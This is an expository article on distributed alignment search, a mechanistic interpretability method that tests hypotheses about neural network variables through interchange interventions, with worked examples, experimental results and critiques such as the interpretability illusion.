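# Distributed alignment search as a test of interpretability hypotheses

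## How distributed alignment search tests a hypothesis about a network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests claims about how an artificial neural network arrives at its outputs, such as "this network computes the variable V and uses it". Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* as a tool for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks in terms of algorithms a person can follow. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector of activations, one number per neuron. Anyone who has the network can read these numbers, but it is hard to work out what they represent and then test whether that interpretation is true.

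An older and simpler tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a layer's activations. If the probe does well, the information is present in that layer, but the network may not use it. Training and scoring a probe don't involve any later layers, so its score would be the same even if the next layer multiplied everything by zero.

Probes can decode information that a network makes little or no use of. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small language models that process sequences of balanced brackets, whose structure is known exactly. Probes could recover depth and distance in the bracket structure, even on inputs unlike the training data, but deleting the parts of the activations that those probes relied on had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. In image models that count objects,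 *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that some middle-layer activations influenced the predicted count although probes could only weakly decode the count from them. Probes could decode the count accurately from final-layer activations at the same objects, but those activations had no influence on the output.

So a probe can miss a variable that the network uses or find one that it doesn't use. To learn whether a network uses V, researchers have to change V inside the network and observe the effect on the output.

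### Swapping values between inputs

The hypothesis must be specific enough to predict the effect of such a change. In DAS it takes the form of a *high-level causal model*, which is a small algorithm with named intermediate variables. In one task from the DAS paper, the input is four objects (w, x, y, z), and the correct output is "true" if the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) both consist of identical objects or both consist of different ones. One algorithm computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the two results. Another only carries the identity of w forward and does all the comparisons in the final step. Both give the correct output on every input, so a researcher can't tell which one a network resembles from its behaviour alone.

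An *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, does distinguish them. It needs a *base input*, which the model is processing, and a *source input*, which supplies a value for some internal variable. The researcher runs the model on the source, records the variable's value, then runs the model on the base with the variable forced to that value.

The right output for the base (A, A, B, C) is "false". If the source is (D, D, E, E), the variable "w = x" in the algorithm that compares pairs is true for both inputs, so swapping it changes nothing and the output stays "false". In the algorithm that carries w forward, the swap replaces A with D. The first pair is then D and A, so both pairs differ and the output becomes "true". If researchers can find where a network is supposed to store the variable, they can make the same swap there, and the network's output will support one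 algorithm over the other.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proposed this as a test of whether an algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network. The idea behind the term is that there are two ways to get from an intervention on the network to a result in the algorithm's vocabulary. One can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate what comes out. Or one can translate the input and the intervention first, and then run the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two routes always end in the same place. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the network, $\mathcal{H}$ for the high-level causal model, $I \leftarrow i$ for setting an internal state $I$ to the value $i$, and $\tau$ for the translation. The condition is then

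$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention that has a translation. Mathematicians would say that intervening and translating commute.

The translation is obvious for inputs and outputs, but less so for a vector of activations in the middle of the network. Swapping helps because the vector comes from running the network on a known source input. Its translation is the value the variable takes when the algorithm processes the same input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define the translation this way in *Causal Abstraction*, the theoretical companion to this line of work, so nobody has to write it by hand. They add that the definition can fail. If two inputs produce the same activations but the algorithm assigns them different values of the variable, the abstraction doesn't hold.

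### The AND network

This assumes we know where in the network to make the swap. Early work looked for one set of neurons for each variable. A toy network in the DAS paper shows how this approach can fail.

The task is logical AND. The high-level causal model copies its two inputs into variables $V_1$ and $V_2$, then outputs "true" if both are true. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, and it has two hidden neurons whose values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

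$$h_1 = \cos(20^\circ)\,x_1 - \sin(20^\circ)\,x_2 \approx 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2$$

$$h_2 = \sin(20^\circ)\,x_1 + \cos(20^\circ)\,x_2 \approx 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network adds the two neurons, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero. It gets all four cases right:

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (F, F) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
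| (F, T) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (T, F) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (T, T) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The hypothesis that neuron 1 holds $V_1$ and neuron 2 holds $V_2$ fails when the base is (F, T) and the source is (T, T). In the algorithm, the swap sets $V_1$ to true while $V_2$ is already true, so the hypothesis predicts "true". In the network, the swap replaces the base's −0.34 in neuron 1 with the source's 0.60 and leaves neuron 2 at 0.94. The result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false", and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of exact abstraction.

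The network does represent both inputs, but each neuron holds a mixture of them. Changing the first input from false to true should add 0.94 to neuron 1 and 0.34 to neuron 2. The swap added only the 0.94, so the sum fell short of the threshold.

Describing the same two activations with different axes fixes the problem. Rotating the vector $(h_1, h_2)$ by −20 degrees undoes the network's own rotation and gives new coordinates $(y_1, y_2)$, which are the two inputs. These are (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which means "true", as the hypothesis predicts. The network and the hypothesis are the same in both tests, so the first test failed because of its arbitrary choice of basis.

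The method is called "distributed" because a variable may occupy a *subspace*, a set of directions in the activation space that need not line up with single neurons, and one neuron may help represent several variables. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes swaps on whole neurons as implicitly assuming that each variable is located in a particular set of neurons.

### Searching for the rotation

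Nobody can read the right rotation off the weights of a trained network, as one can with the toy network. DAS finds it by gradient descent, the same procedure of small, repeated corrections used to train networks.

The swap itself follows the pattern of the example. Let $h(b)$ be the activation vector that the base input $b$ produces at some chosen place in the network, and let $h(s_j)$ be the vector from the source input for the $j$-th of $m$ variables. The *alignment map* $R$ is an invertible function that re-expresses activations so that each variable has its own coordinates. In standard DAS it is a rotation. It divides the space into perpendicular subspaces $Y_1, \dots, Y_m$, one per variable, and a remainder $Y_0$. The *distributed interchange intervention* replaces $h(b)$ with

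$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\Big(\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_0}\big(R\,h(b)\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{Proj}_{Y_j}\big(R\,h(s_j)\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the given subspace. In words, rotate the base and source vectors, take each variable's coordinates from its source and everything else from the base, and rotate back. The network then carries on from $h^{*}$ as if it had produced that vector itself.

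With a single variable that occupies $k$ dimensions, the formula reduces to $h^{*} = h(b) + QQ^{\top}\big(h(s) - h(b)\big)$, where the $k$ columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the variable's subspace. The intervention moves the base towards the source only along those directions. In the AND network, $Q$ is the single direction (0.94, 0.34). Most of the rotation matrix is unnecessary when only one variable is being tested. Recent work, such as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), learns only the $k$ columns. A two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional layer then takes 1,024 parameters, compared with 262,144 for the full rotation.

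Training $R$ requires examples of what the network should output after a swap. To make each example, the researcher samples a base and a source, performs the interchange intervention on the hypothesized high-level causal model, and records its output as the label. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a study of Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The prompt asks Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lies between two prices, and the hypothesis is that Alpaca computes a true-or-false variable for "the amount is above the lower price". Suppose the base has prices of 2.50 and 7.50 dollars and an amount of 1.50, while the source has prices of 3.50 and 8.50 and an amount of 9.50. The correct answer to each is "No", since the first amount is too low and the second too high. The swap changes the base's value for "above the lower price"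 from false to the source's value, true. The label is then "Yes", because 1.50 is still below the base's upper price of 7.50.

Labels like this one make the test harder to pass. The model would not answer yes to either prompt on its own, so copying over the source's final answer would give the wrong output. The swap has to change one of the two values that determine the answer and leave the other unchanged.

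The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output distribution after the swap and the label, a standard measure that is small when the network gives the label high probability. Write $\mathcal{L}^{R}_{s}(b)$ for the network's output on $b$ after a distributed interchange with source $s$, and $\mathcal{H}_{s}(b)$ for the algorithm's output after the matching swap. For one variable, DAS looks for the rotation that minimises

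$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{L}^{R}_{s}(b),\ \mathcal{H}_{s}(b)\big).$$

With several variables, the sum runs over several sources. Before DAS, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used this objective to train networks, adjusting their weights until they implemented a given algorithm. DAS keeps both the network and the algorithm fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust only $R$, so training can't succeed by changing the weights to suit the hypothesis.

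The matrix must stay orthogonal at every step, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles. This keeps the subspaces perpendicular, so swapping one variable doesn't change the coordinates of the others. The general definition requires only that the map be invertible, so it also allows non-linear versions.

DAS uses gradient descent in place of an exhaustive search, which would be impractically slow. If a variable occupies 16 neurons in a layer of 32, there are about 600 million candidate sets. In the DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues estimated that trying them all would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years, against 502 seconds for DAS. The exhaustive search would also have covered only whole neurons, so it would have missed the answer in the AND network. However, gradient descent can settle on a rotation that is better than similar rotations but not the best overall. Researchers usually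 guard against this by running the search from several random starting points and keeping the best result.

The score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level causal model predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathrm{Inputs}|^{2}} \sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\Big[\tau\big(\mathcal{L}^{R}_{s}(b)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{s}(b)\Big].$$

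The bracket is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. With $m$ sources, the exponent becomes $m+1$. When a task has too many inputs to enumerate, researchers estimate the share from a sample of pairs held out of training. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy on the task.

The AND network has four possible inputs, and so sixteen pairs of base and source. Swapping neuron 1 as a stand-in for $V_1$ gives the predicted output in every pair except the one worked through above. That is an IIA of 94 per cent, so a wrong alignment can come close to a perfect score. Swapping the first rotated coordinate instead gives the predicted output in all sixteen pairs.

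### What the user chooses, and what Boundless DAS learns

Gradient descent finds the rotation, but the user has to come up with the hypothesis, so an algorithm nobody has thought of goes untested. The user also picks the layer and, in a language model, the token position, because the model has a separate activation vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. One could in principle rotate the vectors of many tokens together, but the matrix grows with the square of their combined length. Alpaca's vectors have 4,096 entries, so a rotation for one token has 16.8 million parameters, while a rotation for ten tokens would have about 1.7 billion. In practice, people run the search separately at many combinations of layer and position and compare the scores.

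In standard DAS, the user must also fix the size of each subspace. If it is too small, part of the variable stays in the base, as it did when the swap moved only one neuron of the AND network. If it is too large, the swap may also transfer information that belongs to other variables. Testing every possible size for a layer with 1,024 dimensions would require training 1,024 separate rotations. People instead try a handful of sizes and risk missing the right one. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) still lists the manual search over sizes as a requirement of the standard method.

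*Boundless DAS*, which Wu and colleagues developed for the Alpaca study, learns the size along with the rotation. The obstacle is that a size is a whole number, and gradient descent needs quantities that it can nudge. Their solution is to give each variable a block of consecutive coordinates in the rotated space and to make the edges of the block soft. Consecutive coordinates are no real restriction, since the rotation is free to place any direction in any slot, and only the length of the block remains to be found. If the block for variable $j$ runs from boundary $c_j$ to boundary $c_{j+1}$, coordinate $i$ gets the weight

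$$M_j(i) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - c_j}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{c_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. Well inside the block both factors are near 1. Outside it, one of them is near 0. The intervention then blends instead of swapping. Each rotated coordinate becomes a weighted average, with weight $M_j(i)$ on the source for variable $j$ and whatever weight is left over on the base. Since the weights vary smoothly with the boundaries, gradient descent can move the boundaries.

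The temperature $\beta$ controls how blurred the boundaries are. Training anneals $\beta$, lowering it steadily from 50 to 0.1. At the start, as long as the other boundary is far away, a coordinate 100 places inside a boundary has a weight of about 0.88 and one 100 places outside has a weight of about 0.12, so many coordinates influence which way the boundary moves. By the end, a coordinate one place inside has a weight above 0.999, and the blend is almost identical to an ordinary swap. For the final evaluation, the method rounds every weight to 0 or 1, so the reported IIA refers to a subspace of definite size.

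One training run thus replaces the whole series of runs at different sizes. In the Alpaca experiments, Wu and colleagues forced all variables in a hypothesis to have subspaces of equal size, for simplicity. The cross-entropy loss alone does not explicitly favor a small subspace over a large one. The code tutorial *Boundless DAS* (Wu, 2023) adds a penalty on the boundary to the loss, which pushes the subspace to shrink unless shrinking reduces accuracy. The tutorial trains no parameters in the language model and 16,777,218 in the intervention, nearly all of them entries of the rotation matrix. It still sets the layer to 15 and the token position to 80 by hand.

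## What a high accuracy score is evidence for

In the theory behind DAS, Wu and colleagues write, an IIA of 100 per cent means that the hypothesis describes a correct causal structure in the network, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". In practice, people often draw stronger conclusions from lower scores. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), users of DAS assume that an alignment map with a low loss is sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm. In one of the 2023 experiments that established the method, a perfect score was consistent with two different accounts of the same network.

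### Hierarchical equality

In the first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to compare two pairs of objects, (w, x) and (y, z), until it made no mistakes. They then ran DAS with three hypotheses about the network's intermediate variables. The table gives the highest IIA for each hypothesis at any subspace size they tried. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| Hypothesised variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
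|---|---|---|---|
| "w = x" and "y = z" | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| "w = x" only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of w | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

DAS found almost no sign of the algorithm that carries w forward, but it found the two comparisons in layer 1. The scores drop after layer 1, presumably because the network has begun to combine the two results.

The rotation made a large difference. For the pair of comparisons in layer 1, a search over blocks of neighbouring neurons reached an accuracy of only 0.60, and the neuron-aligned map nearest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. Someone who tested only neuron-aligned maps would probably have rejected a hypothesis that fits perfectly with the learned rotation.

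These are the best results from three random seeds, measured on the training pairs. Overfitting is a minor concern because the rotation has at most 1,024 entries and Geiger and colleagues trained it on 640,000 pairs. Reporting the best seed makes sense for testing whether a good alignment exists, but it doesn't show how often the search fails to find one.

The second row also shows that an incomplete hypothesis can still score well on IIA. A network that computes both comparisons also computes the first, so "w = x" alone scores almost as well as the two together. The two hypotheses are compatible, and the small difference between their scores is no reason to choose one over the other.

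### Two words or one relation

The second experiment used BERT, a 12-layer language model, on a dataset called Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI). Each example is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, and the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments", because they may still be playing other instruments.

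The hypothesis was that BERT computes one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, then flips the entailment variable if there is a negation. At layer 9, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00 for this pair of variables. It also found alignments with an IIA of 1.00 for the entailment variable alone, at every subspace size tested.

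Geiger and colleagues then froze the first rotation and trained a second one within the entailment subspace to look for a smaller subspace that held the identity of one of the two words. The IIA was 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that what had looked like a representation of entailment was a "data structure" containing two words.

The first search could not have distinguished a subspace that holds "taxi" and "car" from one that holds only the value "entails". Copying both words from the source also copies the relation between them, so the later layers give the predicted answer in either case. Swapping one word without the other distinguishes the two cases, because a subspace that held only a true-or-false value would have no individual word to swap. If the subspace holds both words, BERT had not yet compared them at layer 9, so the original hypothesis was wrong about where the comparison happens,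 despite its perfect score.

In the equality network, the same procedure reached only 0.51. Geiger and colleagues took this to mean that the network stores an abstract relation, independent of the objects it relates. They may well be right, but their conclusion rests on a failed search, which is weaker evidence than a successful one.

### Four hypotheses about Alpaca

The third experiment applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca on the price-tagging task, which involves an amount and two prices. Wu and colleagues had trouble finding a suitable task because the open models of 2023 failed most tasks that needed an intermediate step. Alpaca got this one right 85 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly.

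| Hypothesised variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Amount is above the lower price; amount is below the upper price | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two prices, stored as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues accepted the first two hypotheses and rejected the others. Nobody has set a threshold for how large a gap should count, and the raw scores are not quite comparable because each hypothesis has its own set of swaps and its own mix of yes and no labels. The accepted hypotheses score 0.36 to 0.40 above their random-rotation baselines and the rejected ones 0.10 to 0.12 above theirs, which is a clearer separation than the raw scores of 0.86 and 0.72.

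Even so, the rejected hypotheses cover 40 to 48 per cent of the distance from their baseline to Alpaca's own accuracy. One likely reason is that there are only two possible answers, so a network that checks each boundary will often give the output that the interval hypothesis predicts. Scoring rival hypotheses only on swaps for which they predict different outputs would be more informative. Geiger and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing the relative scores of hypotheses when none reaches 100 per cent, but the best-ranked one may still be wrong.

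The location of the high scores gives some further support to the two accepted hypotheses. They scored well in only a few places, notably at layer 10 a little way into the amount and later at the final token. The rejected hypotheses had middling scores at every position.

Stronger evidence came from reusing the alignments in new settings without retraining them. A rotation trained on prices of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars scored 0.94, and it scored 0.95 when the prices were 2.51 and 5.51. Adding an irrelevant sentence such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights" to the start of the prompt lowered the best score only from 0.86, in the main experiment, to 0.83. The best score was also 0.83 when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". A subspace that only pushed the model towards the word "Yes" should have failed the "True" or "False" test. Scores did drop in the top layers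 at the final token, where Alpaca presumably selects its output word.

Another of their checks is less convincing. On inputs that Alpaca got wrong, IIA was 0.71. Wu and colleagues compared this with a task accuracy of zero to suggest that Alpaca was using the same mechanism and narrowly missing the right answer. But zero is too low a baseline, because a swap that has no effect can still count as a success. This happens when the correct answer is "No", Alpaca says "Yes", and the swap should change the answer to "Yes".

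### Random rotations, random networks and wrong labels

A high score could also come from the search itself. Gradient descent adjusts millions of numbers in Alpaca's rotation, and it may find directions that produce the desired outputs even if the network doesn't compute the variable.

Replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the IIA for the two-boundary hypothesis from 0.83 to 0.53 at layer 10. The drop shows that the particular directions matter, but not that they existed as a meaningful unit before the search, because a search that could fit anything would also score higher than a random rotation.

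Running DAS on an untrained network is a better test, since such a network has no algorithm to find. Geiger and colleagues did this for hierarchical equality, using frozen random networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise IIA at all in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, because a wide random layer contains many accidental mechanisms. They saw the result as reassuring because DAS couldn't build new behaviour from nothing, but it also means that a given score is weaker evidence in a wider network.

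Wu and colleagues repeated the test on a randomly initialised LLaMA-7B, the architecture on which Alpaca is based. IIA ranged from 0 to 69 per cent depending on the token, while always giving the most frequent label would have scored 66 per cent. The search could also make the random model favour the words "dog" and "give". These alignments were specific to one set of weights, since IIA fell to zero on all the transfer checks and on a second random model. However, the rejected hypotheses scored only slightly higher in the real Alpaca, at 70 and 72 per cent, so scores in that range are probably very weak evidence for a hypothesis.

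The original study didn't run a random-network control on MoNLI. Weiming Sheng (2026) replicated the experiment and added this control in *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*. Three seeds gave IIAs of 0.87, 0.89 and 0.95, somewhat below the original 1.00. Scores varied by eight points between seeds, so a difference of about that size between two hypotheses could be due to the choice of seed. With all of BERT's weights randomised, the best score was 0.39, which is no sign of a spurious alignment. Sheng doesn't explain why it is below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

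Sheng also randomised the network gradually, starting from the output end. Randomising the final classifier and layer 11 cut IIA to 0.68, and randomising everything down to layer 9, where the swap takes place, cut it to 0.55. Randomising only the classifier barely changed IIA, which was 0.947, although the network's score on the task fell from 0.999 to 0.76. Sheng takes this as a sign that the causal structure lies in the representations and not in the readout. A less favourable reading is that the search found directions that compensated for the damage, since the damaged network gave the predicted answers after a swap more reliably than it solved the original task.

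Finally, Sheng deliberately trained DAS on wrong targets. IIA was 0.507 with shuffled labels and 0.503 with random variables. No method can predict random labels on new examples, so the training loss is more informative. It stayed at about 680 for the shuffled labels, compared with 77 for the real ones, so the rotation could not memorise them either. But Sheng acknowledges testing only obviously wrong hypotheses, and the errors to worry about are plausible ones, such as mistaking two stored words for the relation between them.

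DAS does better with wrong targets when they follow a rule. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven ways of finding a single direction that controls a grammatical choice, such as "is" or "are" after "The author near the senators". They tested 29 tasks on the Pythia family of models. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, swapping along the DAS direction shifted the log odds between the two words by 9.95 on average, against 3.42 for the direction found by a linear probe. They then adjusted each score for how well the method could impose an arbitrary mapping from inputs to outputs. DAS fell to 2.48 while the probe scored 3.79, and the probe scored higher than DAS in every model with 160 million parameters or more.

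So part of DAS's advantage comes from its ability to steer a model in directions that have little to do with the hypothesis. Probe directions had a far smaller unadjusted effect, so this doesn't make probes better at finding causal variables. But a DAS score does need a control trained in the same way. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of how language models process certain complex sentences, trains a second intervention with flipped labels alongside every DAS intervention.

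### Low and middling scores

An intermediate score can mean that the hypothesis is right about some inputs and wrong about others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* gives an example with GPT-2 small trained to compute "(A and B) or C". The researchers used DAS to search for a subspace that held the final answer, and the one they found had an IIA of 0.78. When they grouped inputs by whether swaps between them worked, the main group consisted mostly of inputs where "A and B" was false. The answer for those inputs is C, and the subspace was tracking C.

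Suppose that A, B and C are each true half the time and the subspace holds only C. The swap then gives the predicted output whenever the source's C is true, which is half of all pairs. In the other half, it does so only if base and source agree on "A and B", which happens in 10 cases out of 16. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81. This fits the observed score of roughly 80 per cent for the hypothesis that the subspace holds the answer. The same subspace would score almost perfectly under the hypothesis that it holds C.

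High scores on part of the data can also mislead. The same researchers used a variant of DAS to isolate the language spoken in a city from its other attributes in Llama-3.1 8B. Overall IIA was only 14.3 per cent, but it was around 98 per cent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also score highly within each group.

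A low score doesn't refute the hypothesis. The network may represent the variable in a non-linear form that no rotation can isolate. Or it may store the variable at a layer or token that nobody searched; Wu and colleagues tried 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers. Gradient descent may have stopped at a poor rotation. If the network often gets the task wrong while the algorithm never does, IIA will usually be below 100% even for the right algorithm.

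*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested whether language models store a variable for the carried one when they add two-digit numbers. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the source has nothing to carry. DAS scored at chance in the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and reached 65 per cent at the best layer of Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it non-linearly, but the scores are not enough to tell which.

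### Comparison with other methods

DAS has become the usual method for locating a hypothesised variable, and *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (2026) calls it "the standard for causal variable localization". The MIB results help to explain why. The benchmark compares DAS with several alternatives, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which re-express activations as a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. SAEs learn these features without reference to any hypothesis. For both SAE features and ordinary neurons, the benchmark learns a mask that selects those that best match the variable. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation vector.

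These are the scores for Llama-3.1, as percentages. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is the best layer.

| Method | Position of the right answer, multiple choice | Country of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
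| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

DAS does best on all three variables. SAE features do worse than plain neurons, which counts against the idea that SAEs recover a network's natural units, at least for these variables. DAS's lead is less surprising because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, it is the only method whose features come from training on the hypothesis. They treat it as a ceiling for methods that learn features unsupervised. An SAE might also find a variable that nobody had thought of, which DAS cannot do and this benchmark doesn't measure.

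Best-layer accuracy can make any method look better than it is. When the variable was the answer itself, swapping the whole vector in Gemma-2 scored 100 per cent at the best layer on the simpler multiple-choice task, compared with 97 per cent for DAS. Late in the network, copying the whole vector from the source also copies its answer, so success there is weak evidence of how the model reached that answer.

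Later entries to the benchmark have scored higher than standard DAS. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on two extensions that add non-linear functions to DAS. Both raised the average score for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58 to 70 per cent. Only one was tested on the carry variable, and it scored 53 per cent, no better than standard DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls before anyone treats higher scores as evidence of better explanations.

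## Whether the subspace found is one the network normally uses

A high IIA shows that moving activations along certain directions changes the output as the hypothesis predicts, but the network may not use those directions when nobody intervenes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can succeed by activating a normally inactive pathway through the network. They call this an "interpretability illusion".

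### The argument and a toy network

Swapping values along a single direction $v$ can change the output only if the base and the source differ along $v$ and movement along $v$ affects the later layers. A direction that carries a variable through the network has both properties.

Makelov and colleagues' second premise is that $v$ can get these properties from two unrelated directions. One, $v_n$, differs between base and source but lies in the *nullspace* of the next weight matrix $W$, the set of directions that $W$ maps to zero, so the later layers never receive it. The other, $v_d$, is a *dormant direction*. It hardly varies on normal inputs but would change the output if it moved. Swapping along either one alone does nothing. Swapping along their sum, $v = (v_n + v_d)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the output of $W$ by

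$$W h^{*} - W h(b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(v_n^{\top}(h(s) - h(b))\big)\,W v_d.$$

The bracketed term is the difference between source and base in the nullspace of $W$, which $W$ would normally discard. But a swap along $v$ moves the activation equally far along $v_n$ and $v_d$, and $W$ passes on the movement along $v_d$.

The third premise is that DAS does not penalize such a direction, because its loss depends only on the network's output. If all three premises hold, a successful swap is not enough to show that the network normally uses $v$.

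Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden neurons that copies its input. The input weights are (1, 0, 1) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so an input $x$ produces the activations $(x, 0, x)$ and the output $x$. Neuron 1 varies but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 is always zero but would have an effect. Neuron 3 carries the input to the output. These are the results of swaps with a base of 1 and a source of 5:

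| Direction swapped | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap leaves neuron 3 at the base's value and still produces the source's output. The same would happen for any pair of inputs, so the illusory direction has an IIA of 100 per cent, as neuron 3 does.

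However, Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between the illusory direction and neuron 3 is "artificial" in this network. One can rotate the axes of the hidden layer so that the illusory direction carries the input to the output, while the other two axes are a nullspace direction and a dormant one. Neuron 3 is then a mixture of the nullspace and dormant directions. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the original axes to the rotated ones.

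They therefore base their argument about real models on the boundaries between components. A rotation could only make an illusory direction look faithful in a language model by mixing activations from different parts of the model. They consider such mixtures less principled as explanations, since different components seem to do different jobs.

### The test on GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small is a language model with 12 layers. At each token position it maintains a vector of 768 numbers, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its results. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The MLP layer expands the vector to 3,072 hidden neurons, and an output matrix compresses it back to 768 numbers. The nullspace of that matrix therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions.

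The test used a task called *indirect object identification*. Each prompt contains two names, repeats one of them, and breaks off where the other belongs. If Mary and John go out together and John then hands a drink to someone, the right answer is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small that signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seems to contribute little.

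Makelov and colleagues ran DAS twice, each time to find a single direction for the position of the repeated name, first in the hidden neurons of that MLP layer and then in the residual stream just after it. They tested each direction on names and sentence templates not used in training. The base and source contained the same names in opposite orders, so a successful swap should make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary".

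Their main measure was the *logit difference*, the logarithm of the model's odds for the right name over the repeated one. It averages about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1. The table shows the average percentage by which each swap reduced it. A reduction of 100 per cent makes the two names equally likely, and a negative figure means the swap made the model more confident in the right name.

| What the swap replaced | Decrease in logit difference | IIA |
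|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its nullspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

As the argument predicts, most of the MLP direction's effect depends on its component in the nullspace of the output matrix, which the matrix discards. It also makes sense that replacing the whole layer doesn't help, because that swap gives the dormant direction its source value, which is nearly the same as its base value. Only a swap that ties the dormant direction to the nullspace can push it to an unusual value.

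The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect, although the check is less exact there because no direction in the residual stream is in the nullspace of everything that follows. Makelov and colleagues instead used the directions that three of the name-copying heads don't read. They also found that only the four position heads write to the DAS direction, and that it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. These results are much better evidence than IIA alone that the model uses the direction.

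The illusion also occurs in subspaces with more than one dimension. With 100 dimensions in the MLP layer, the decrease was 62 per cent and IIA was 13 per cent. When Makelov and colleagues split each direction into its nullspace part and the remainder, then swapped both, these figures fell to 17 and 2 per cent. The same procedure made little difference in the residual stream.

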